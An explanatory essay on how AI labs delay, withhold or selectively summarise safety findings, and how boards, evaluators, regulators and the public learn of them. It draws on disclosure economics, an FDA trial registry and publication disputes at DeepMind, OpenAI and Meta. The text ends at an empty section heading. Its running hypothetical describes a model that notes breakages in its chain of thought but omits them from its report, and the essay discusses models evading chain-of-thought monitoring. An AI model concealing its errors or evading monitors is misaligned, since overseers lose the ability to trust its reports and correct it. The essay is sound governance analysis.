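# Delayed and withheld safety research inside AI labs, and what secrecy does to oversight

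## How a safety finding travels from researchers to people who can act on it

Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do much of the testing themselves before anyone else can use the models, so they are usually the first to learn that a model behaves dangerously. A safety finding is any result, warning or observed event inside such a company that bears on whether its AI systems are dangerous or controllable.

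Directors need safety findings to stop an unsafe release, and regulators need them to enforce rules. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows facts that another needs and cannot check. Oversight of AI companies depends on whether people outside a lab's leadership can govern what they learn about late or cannot check.

In a hypothetical case, a research team gives an unreleased model 500 long programming tasks and asks it to end each one with an honest account of what went wrong. In 30 runs (6%), the model breaks something, mentions the breakage in its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer), and then leaves it out of the account. Each of these runs is a small misalignment incident, meaning an event in which an AI system acts against its developer's instructions or intentions, whether or not it causes a security breach.

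A safety finding might pass from the research team to executives, then to the board or its safety committee, then to outside evaluators and regulators, and finally to the public. At each step, someone decides whether to pass it on and in what document.

### How a finding goes missing

Delay means passing a finding on later than the recipient needed it. The executives hear about the 6% in March, say, and the directors hear in June, a week after the launch they might have stopped. Delay can happen in good faith, because checking a result takes time and people disagree about how much checking should come first. In October 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he gave no timeline (*OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, The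 Straits Times). He added that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know as soon as the company does.

Withholding a finding means not passing it on at all. The board sees a launch plan with nothing in it about hidden mistakes.

A selective summary is hard to object to because every word in it may be true. It might accurately say that "the model reported its work accurately in 94% of runs" or that "we saw some incomplete reporting in stress tests and have a fix under way". A director could read either sentence and never learn the alarming part, which is that the breakage appeared in the model's own reasoning but not in its account of the work.

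A team can also fail to investigate in the first place. It notices three odd transcripts, has a deadline, and never runs the 500 tasks. There is then no finding to withhold, and the company can truthfully say it has no evidence of its model concealing errors. Outsiders are least likely to catch this failure afterwards, because a test that nobody ran leaves no report to find. A late report has a date on it, and a buried or trimmed one usually leaves an original that a court or a leaker can produce.

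Companies can at least disclose the gaps in their safety research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of severe risk. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, but admits that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers know where its understanding is limited.

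A director can be told about a finding without being able to check it. If executives tell her the figure is 6%, she learns only what they believe or what they want her to believe. To check the number, she would need the transcripts, or else the model, the test and someone competent to run it. A legal deadline for disclosure would address delay, but it wouldn't give her the means to check.

### Researchers and executives

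The research team can check a finding without taking anyone's word for it, because it has the transcripts and the model and can rerun the test with different wording. The researchers and their manager decide whether to write an internal report, how alarming it sounds and who gets it. Showing the work to outsiders requires a separate internal approval, called publication review.

The wording of that report can affect which risk tier the model appears to fit. One set of OpenAI's risk tiers covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A tier 1 model deceives in narrow, highly prompted scenarios. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought. The model in the example fits neither description well, because nobody prompted it to hide anything but the researchers caught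 it by reading its chain of thought. They could honestly emphasize how artificial the tasks were, which would suggest something close to tier 1, or the absence of any prompt, which would suggest something worse. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

If someone treats the 30 runs as an incident, OpenAI's staff follow an internal response plan. They judge whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams should know. They also look for the root cause and analyse whether the law requires the company to report the event to anyone outside. The plan has its own definitions, which OpenAI describes as built for operational decision-making but does not include in the framework. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the hidden mistakes would be handled under this plan or counted as one more evaluation result.

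Evaluation results reach company leaders by another route. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and broader safety policy, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Similarly, at Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that rest on it can go ahead, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

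Executives can check the finding almost as well as researchers can, because they can order a rerun or ask for the raw transcripts, though a busy one will more likely read the summary. They are also responsible for the launch date, and they have legal and commercial reasons to handle a bad result with care. Much of what the directors learn about the 6% depends on what these executives put in the board briefing.

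### The board

What a board can do with the briefing depends partly on who appoints its directors. At OpenAI, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

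The Safety and Security Committee, which would matter most for the hypothetical finding, is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives the committee authority to require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

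Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the body above its board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect four of the seven directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include electing the other three directors. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so public shareholders now also depend on the company to be candid.

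Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Alphabet's directors oversee it along with search, advertising and cloud computing.

None of this gets the 30 transcripts to a director. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a launch, but its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The coalition is a critic working from a thin public record, and such staff may exist. Still, OpenAI had not said how the committee hears about safety incidents, so the coalition asked it to disclose this. OpenAI also has not said publicly what "safety and security" covers, and the committee's approval rights depend on that phrase. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the committee only as the body that sees material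 updates to the framework, and refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for how the company decides on deployments.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a foundation director since September 2026, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A committee member who sits on both boards may hear more about the company's affairs but also has more reason to want the launch to go ahead.

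At Anthropic, the finding would naturally go to a board committee on safety and risk. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026) lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so each would need someone to interpret the transcripts, and the obvious choice would be an Anthropic employee.

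The board and the trust do have one explicit veto. Both must approve a Risk Report, Anthropic's formal assessment of the dangers of its models, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. According to Sharma, this requirement would not apply if the executives argued instead that the hidden mistakes were minor in themselves. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

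### Evaluators and regulators

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or practices. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI credits it with first proposing responsible scaling policies, which are developers' written rules for strengthening safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their developers. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that evaluates frontier models, some of them before release.

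The company normally decides whether any of them hears about the 6%. OpenAI writes in its 2026 framework that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. *Not For Private Gain* interprets that "may" as a retreat from the *Preparedness Framework*, which makes work with third parties part of the policy.

An evaluator with access to the model can write its own 500 tasks and count the concealed errors, which a director usually cannot do. Its report then rests on its own evidence. But it needs the same version of the model that the researchers tested and access to the chain of thought, and it has to think of looking for hidden mistakes. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's, can learn what to look for by asking people there what worries them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify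 its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

Regulators receive filings. For models that its framework covers, OpenAI records its risk assessments and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report. Separate reports cover particular events. A report of a "critical safety incident" goes to California under SB 53, and a report of a "serious incident" goes to the European Union's AI Office under the EU AI Act. The company first judges whether an event fits either definition, and a test result that hurt nobody may well fit neither.

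That leaves the Model Report, which has loose deadlines. For models under the EU act, OpenAI commits to updating the report, after a fresh risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. A finding the company regards as troubling but not decisive could stay out of the regulator's copy for a long time without anyone breaking the policy.

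Unlike an invited evaluator, a regulator with legal powers can demand documents. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and a filing that omits a test gives it no reason to ask about that test.

### The public

A developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards to the public in a document called a system card, and chooses how much of each test to describe. It normally publishes the card when the model launches, so a model that never launches may never have one.

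The most capable models start out in internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The researchers, who work at or with Apollo Research, expect a growing number of advanced systems to remain internal, possibly for as long as they are in use. They acknowledge that little public information exists about how companies use such systems, and call that gap a governance problem in its own right. They propose a system card, written before internal use begins, for cleared staff and relevant government agencies but not the public.

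Nolan's article includes the judgement that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That seems about right for a test on a lab's own machines, unless someone leaks the results. It is a little too strong for incidents that affect outsiders, who can disclose them. OpenAI lists regulators and the press among the channels through which it may first detect a problem.

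Suppose the company does publish, but retrains the model between the finding and the launch. The rate of hidden mistakes falls from 6% to 1%, and the system card gives the 1% figure. Anyone with access to the released model can partly check this by giving it programming tasks and looking for errors it fails to mention. But the training may have made the model more candid, or it may have made the model stop mentioning its mistakes in the chain of thought, where the researchers were looking. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the earlier model and the earlier transcripts, which the company holds.

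## Why a lab might hold a finding back

A company that finds its model hiding mistakes in 6% of test runs could have several reasons not to disclose it, some of them good. But few of the good reasons justify withholding the finding from everyone. For example, the danger that attackers might read a report is no reason to keep it from the company's own directors. So it matters which audiences a stated reason applies to, and for how long.

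### Reasons to wait

The most ordinary reason is that nobody has verified the result yet. The 6% might come from a bug in the test or a misreading of the chain of thought, and a company that announces it and then retracts it has alarmed people for nothing. That justifies a delay while someone checks, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the board waiting. Executives can tell a director "we saw this in 30 runs and are rechecking" without overclaiming, and she may have to vote on a launch before the recheck ends. The reason also weakens with time, because a company still verifying after several months either isn't trying very hard or has a result that has held up.

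An unpatched vulnerability also justifies a delay. If a lab finds that a certain kind of prompt gets any user past its model's safeguards, publishing that before the fix gives attackers a working method. Security researchers commonly give a software maker time to repair a flaw before they publish, and a lab can reasonably ask for the same if it sets a date and warns anyone else whose systems are exposed.

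These delays may protect less than they used to. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models responsibly, considers a case in which AI makes software flaws very easy to find. Attackers then find the flaw whether or not anyone discloses it, so timing the disclosure carefully no longer delays them. The defender's only head start comes from having a newer model than the attacker.

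### Reasons to tell some people and not others

Some findings would still be dangerous to publish after any plausible delay. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may include instructions that would help a person make one, and patching the model wouldn't make those instructions safe to release. A company can justifiably keep the methods of such a test from the public indefinitely, but a regulator that can store them securely still needs them to judge the test.

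Detailed findings can also expose a model's design or a company's plans. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses these risks for models that companies use in their own research. Details could show competitors how a lab works or alert them to a new training run. News that a lab has moved computing power towards automating its research could push rivals to do the same. Adversaries or a misaligned model could use a description of the safeguards to get around them.

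One proposal is to split the information by audience. The public gets a high-level or redacted summary, while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive details through secure channels. Some facts, such as which family an internal model belongs to, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. This seems right for design secrets. A finding such as "the model hid errors in 6% of runs" gives a competitor almost nothing to copy. The arrangement depends on regulators keeping secrets, and a lab might reasonably worry about how well a small agency protects its files. That is a reason to insist on secure handling, or to let officials read the material on the company's premises.

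Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules in other dangerous industries, including those for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found that targeted sharing of safety-critical information was a recurring theme.

A lab may also hold a finding back to protect third parties' privacy. A transcript may contain a customer's code or private messages, and an organisation that an AI agent has broken into may not want its name in the news. Privacy is hardly a reason to keep the break-in from the organisation itself, and the lab can usually remove names before it publishes.

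Some developers have promised to share evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' written policies on how openly they commit to do so, with scores from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with commitments to give summaries to the public and its staff and to share results with government bodies, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It was "aiming" to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety, but it did not commit to publishing the results.

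### Reasons that justify neither delay nor withholding

A launch date is a poor reason to hold back a finding, because the people who could postpone the release need to see the finding before the launch. The company would be withholding it from them because they might act on it.

Legal liability is a more defensible reason to hold a finding back. A memo recording that a company knew about a hazard can become evidence against it in court, so executives will want a lawyer to review the wording. The lawyer's advice can stay private. But the risks of a lawsuit and of damage to the company's reputation both grow with the seriousness of the finding, so a rule that accepted either risk as grounds for secrecy would give labs the strongest case for withholding the most serious findings.

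A better argument about reputation is that a lab that publishes embarrassing results gets bad headlines, while rivals that publish none look safer. This can happen, and it is a good reason to make every lab report the same things. But it doesn't justify withholding results from a regulator, who can read them without generating headlines.

Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove the reputational problem, because a regulator who sees a company's practices in private may still find them concerning. They reply that developers benefit from identifying worrying uses of a model, since they can address those uses before they lead to an accident or enforcement. That benefit is a good reason for a company to look for problems, but a much weaker reason to tell anyone what it finds.

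A share offering can give a company a reason to hold back a bad finding, because the finding could lower the price at which it sells its shares. The buyers of those shares have an interest in hearing about it. Economic theory is less clear about what executives will do. The model in *Not Only What But also When* predicts that managers who care more about the short-term share price, such as those about to issue shares, are more likely to disclose early. This incentive probably speeds up the disclosure of good news more than bad news.

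Outsiders rarely know why a company held a finding back. An executive who wants to protect a launch date can truthfully say that the team is still verifying the result. Whether this works depends on what outsiders conclude from the company's silence, which economists have studied since the early 1980s.

### When silence gives a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If he says "there are at least six apples in the box", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers will assume the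 worst that his words allow, he does best to state the true number.

When a lab doesn't publish a test result, outsiders may assume the result is bad, which gives labs with better results a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose safety results run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely, and each lab wants outsiders to think its result is high. If only labs above 0.5 publish, outsiders will estimate that the silent ones average 0.25. Labs between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by publishing. Once they publish, outsiders will lower their estimate for the remaining labs to 0.125, and so on, until only a lab with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

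Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to give a decision-maker. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, she should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable to it. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

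Both results assume that outsiders can verify what the company tells them. Grossman's example of an unverifiable claim is a doctor calling himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody can settle what "best" means. "Our model is safe" is unverifiable for the same reason. Both results also assume that outsiders know the company has a finding.

### When silence works

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep some information to themselves. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose. Similarly, a lab can withhold a bad result if outsiders can't tell whether it has run the test.

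How much a lab can hide depends on p, the chance that it has a result. If results are scored from 0 to 1 and disclosure is free and verifiable, the lab will publish any result above some threshold t and withhold any result below it.

A silent lab is in one of two positions. With probability 1 − p it has no result, and outsiders' best guess about it is the overall average, ½. With probability p × t it has a result below t, and the average of those results is t/2. So outsiders' estimate of a silent lab is:

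[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A lab whose result is exactly t must gain nothing either way, so this estimate has to equal t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives:

(1 − p)(1 − 2t) = p × t²

Adding (1 − p) × t² to both sides turns this into:

(1 − p)(1 − t)² = t²

With q = √(1 − p), taking square roots gives q(1 − t) = t, so t = q/(1 + q). The overall chance that the lab stays silent is q, and the share of silences that hide a result is 1 − q.

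| Chance that the lab has a result (p) | It withholds results below (t) | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p = 0.5, a lab with a bad result of 0.1 can stay silent and outsiders will rate it at 0.41. This hurts labs that have no result, which deserve a rating of 0.5 but also get 0.41 because they can't prove they have nothing to hide. Outsiders' ratings of silent labs are right on average, but outsiders can't tell which of those labs are hiding a bad result.

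If a regulator is 99% sure that a lab has a result (p = 0.99), the lab can hide only the worst 9% of results. But those are probably the results the regulator would most want to see.

Outsiders therefore gain from knowing that a lab ran a particular test, even before they know the result. That knowledge moves p to 1, and the threshold falls to zero. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes a similar option for how embedded evaluators might report. The company or evaluator would announce that a review had taken place and give its purpose and dates, but not its findings. The paper suggests that this might make developers more willing to take part while keeping reviews from being entirely secret. If the unravelling argument holds, the announcement could also put pressure on the company to publish the findings, because people would start asking what they were.

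Requiring companies to announce their tests could also discourage testing. Dye's model treats the chance that a company has information as fixed, but a lab decides which tests to run. If announcing a test means having to release its result, a company worried about the result may not run the test. An announcement rule therefore works better alongside a rule that requires certain tests.

### Where the model fits labs badly

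A lab may hold a finding back because disclosing it is costly. Dye was writing about information whose release would not change a firm's future earnings, but releasing many safety findings would change them. Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, work through an older model in which disclosure has a fixed cost. On the same 0 to 1 scale, suppose that cost is 0.1. A lab whose result is at the cutoff T ends up with T − 0.1 if it publishes and T/2, the average of the withheld results, if it stays silent. These are equal at T = 0.2, so the lab withholds any result below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has one. A confidential report to a regulator may avoid much of the cost, which is another reason to split information by audience.

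The pressure to disclose a finding also depends on silence hurting the lab. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty won't pay for it, but someone who buys a coding assistant may care a lot about hidden bugs and very little about a small chance of catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Customers could correctly infer that a silent lab has found a problem and keep buying, in which case only a regulator or a board can make the lab regret its silence.

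*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether each developer discloses the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce its risk evaluations. Without them, readers largely have to take the developer's word for a published figure. An outside evaluator can help, but the review of 12 companies' safety policies found that none had promised to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. If an evaluator publishes nothing, it may therefore be hard to tell why.

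A single scale from bad to good is also too simple, because people can judge the same finding differently. If a model turns out to be alarmingly good at breaking into computers, a regulator may consider that a hazard, while an investor may see something the lab could sell.

Companies also disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to a study of company forecasts that Smith cites. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news for too long. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proposes instead that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead firms to reveal unfavourable results. AI labs sometimes allow unfavourable findings to be published too. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems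 and found several new vulnerabilities.

People who work at AI labs talk, so a withheld finding may leak. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model and found that a higher chance of a leak has two opposing effects. It makes information harder to hide, but it also means that when nothing leaks, outsiders are more inclined to believe there was nothing to find, so a manager who keeps the secret gains more from it.

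### What a register revealed about antidepressants

Medicine offers a way to test whether outsiders benefit from knowing which studies were run. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the results and raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article about each trial.

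| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered 51% of the full set of trials positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective against placebo than the complete data did.

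Of the 23 missing trials, 22 had failed to show a clear benefit, so silence was a sign of bad news here, much as Dye's model implies. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors and sponsors never submitted the papers or journals rejected them, so the study doesn't prove that the companies hid the trials. The cause makes little difference to a doctor trying to interpret a gap in the literature.

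The register did not prevent any of this. FDA reviewers knew about all 74 trials, while doctors reading the journals mostly had no way to know what was missing. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In the model's terms, p was 1 for the regulator and much lower for prescribers. An AI regulator with a confidential list of tests could likewise be well informed while customers and the press learned nothing from it.

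Knowing that a trial existed also would not have exposed the 11 articles that each presented a disappointing trial as positive. Nine left out the result that the researchers had planned to treat as the main one, and the other two played it down. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the set to 105 trials, points out that nobody could have identified such switches without the FDA's reviews. A useful register has to record what a test was supposed to measure as well as that it took place.

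Reporting of antidepressant trials improved after medical journals and US law tightened the rules on registering trials and reporting results in 2005 and 2007. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for older drugs by the same paper's count). With so few trials, all from one class of drug, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules. More than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or misdescribed.

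AI evaluations may also come to be registered in advance, as clinical trials are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a forthcoming protocol, PREP-eval, for registering evaluations before they are run and reporting them afterwards. But a clinical trial takes months and needs patients, while a lab can run an evaluation in an afternoon and discard it the same day, so a list of every run would be too long to use. The obvious remedy is to register only the evaluations a lab will rely on when it decides to release a model, as the FDA does with the tests a company will rely on when it asks for approval. That would leave out the informal experiments in which researchers often first notice something odd.

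## Review before publication

Outsiders learn of a lab's informal experiments only if somebody writes them up, and a researcher at an AI company has to get her write-up through publication review before she can post it.

Suppose the team that caught its model hiding mistakes in 6% of runs wants to publish a paper about it. The lead author submits a draft, and her manager checks that the result holds up. Several people outside the team may then read it. A security specialist might look for details that would help an attacker, a product manager for anything a competitor could copy, and a lawyer for sentences a plaintiff could quote. A press officer might consider what headlines the paper would lead to. Depending on the company, any of them might be able to refuse the paper or embargo it, which means delaying publication for a fixed time.

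A reviewer who dislikes a paper can delay or weaken it without rejecting it. He can ask for one more experiment, then for the same experiment on a newer model, until the conference deadline has passed and the finding describes a model no longer in use. He can ask for "our model conceals its errors" to be changed to "language models may under-report errors", which is true but no longer about the company. He can also simply not reply. After a year or two, researchers learn which projects will be approved and stop proposing the others.

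### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and DeepMind could hold papers it judged strategic for six months.

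Much of this looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, but Google was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. A company with that history will want to keep its next training method secret for a while, and doing so does little harm to public safety.

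Some of the reported refusals are harder to defend. Three former scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that exposed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared with its rivals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because it didn't want to seem hostile. Such a paper can contain a safety finding that the other company and its customers urgently need. Blocking it may have done users little harm if DeepMind warned the rival privately, but if DeepMind told nobody, users went on relying on a system it knew to be weak.

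DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said it still shared a lot of research and was balancing its commitment to the field against strategic and competitive interests. That is a fair defence of an embargo on trade secrets, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind should delay a paper that makes Gemini look bad.

The story has seven sources, a respectable number for a report on a company's internal rules, but the three who spoke about Gemini's weaknesses had all left the company, and some former staff had a personal grievance. One told the newspaper that a ban on publishing was "a career killer for a researcher", and ITdaily reports that some people quit over it. Their departures could make later papers easier to stop, since the people who care most about publishing leave first.

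### OpenAI's economists

The cases at OpenAI and Meta concern social harm rather than the control of advanced AI. OpenAI's economists study jobs, and the Meta researchers studied young people on social media and in virtual reality. Still, both cases show how a company treats unwelcome research about its own products. Lawsuits have also forced Meta to hand over internal messages, so outsiders can see some of the review as it happened.

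In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. The report relied on four people close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of the economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR.

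OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, runs the team and reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A forecast of large job losses would make it harder for Lehane to argue OpenAI's case to governments. That gives him a motive to prefer findings favorable to AI, but it is not evidence that he blocked a paper. The team had recently published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

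OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but should also "build solutions", because it is the one putting AI into the world (Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* quotes part of the memo). It is reasonable to ask a company to build solutions, but requiring one before a paper can be published would be a bad rule, because outsiders most need early warning of problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Under that rule, the team with the 6% result might have to wait years to publish.

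Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, wrote when he left in 2024 that OpenAI was so prominent, and its work "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff to other teams. Review of this kind can keep a paper from being published even if nobody wants to suppress it, because several reviewers may each have a reasonable objection.

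Cunningham's message and the four anonymous accounts are good evidence of a dispute inside the team, but much weaker evidence of how many papers went unpublished because of it. OpenAI had published research in 2023 on which occupations AI might automate, so the complaint is that the company later became more guarded about publishing such work.

### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers disclosed documents about the company's handling of safety research. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, who worked there from 2018 to 2024, described Meta's review process to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He said that after an earlier whistleblower, Frances Haugen, went to Congress in 2021, Meta began requiring researchers on sensitive subjects to share their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer, who had to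 approve the work at every stage.

Having a lawyer approve a research plan goes much further than reviewing a finished paper, because the lawyer can affect what the researchers ask. Sattizahn studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets and found that 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He alleges that Meta told him to describe the harm as industry-wide. He also says that Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his later research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Research in Germany found that children using the headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos, and he alleges that Meta told him to erase the evidence.

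Savage (2025) gave the same subcommittee a similar account in *Statement of Cayce Savage*. She had led research on youth safety in virtual reality and concluded that Meta was "uninterested" in listening to its users.

Former employees' allegations are no longer the only evidence, because a court has since read some of Meta's internal messages. The District of Columbia, which was suing Meta over harm to teenagers, wanted four documents that Meta said were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's legal advice confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described their contents in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025.

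The four messages were sent between Meta researchers from late 2022 to mid-2023. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third is about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth is about a presentation on harmful content that the researchers planned to give to Meta's own executives, so the lawyers were advising on that finding before the executives had seen it.

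Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or comparable misconduct. She found only probable cause, and wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had engaged in such misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That statement could be true even if the lawyers' advice changed what went into a report.

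A month later, school districts suing Meta separately alleged that it had ended a 2020 study called Project Mercury and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative", though a staff researcher insisted that they were valid. The study, which Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

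Meta says it stopped Project Mercury, its study of people who gave up Facebook, because the method was flawed. The objection is scientifically valid, since participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But a company with that worry could publish the study with the caveat or pay for a better one. The public learned of the study about five years after Meta ran it.

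### The Meta litigation in late 2026

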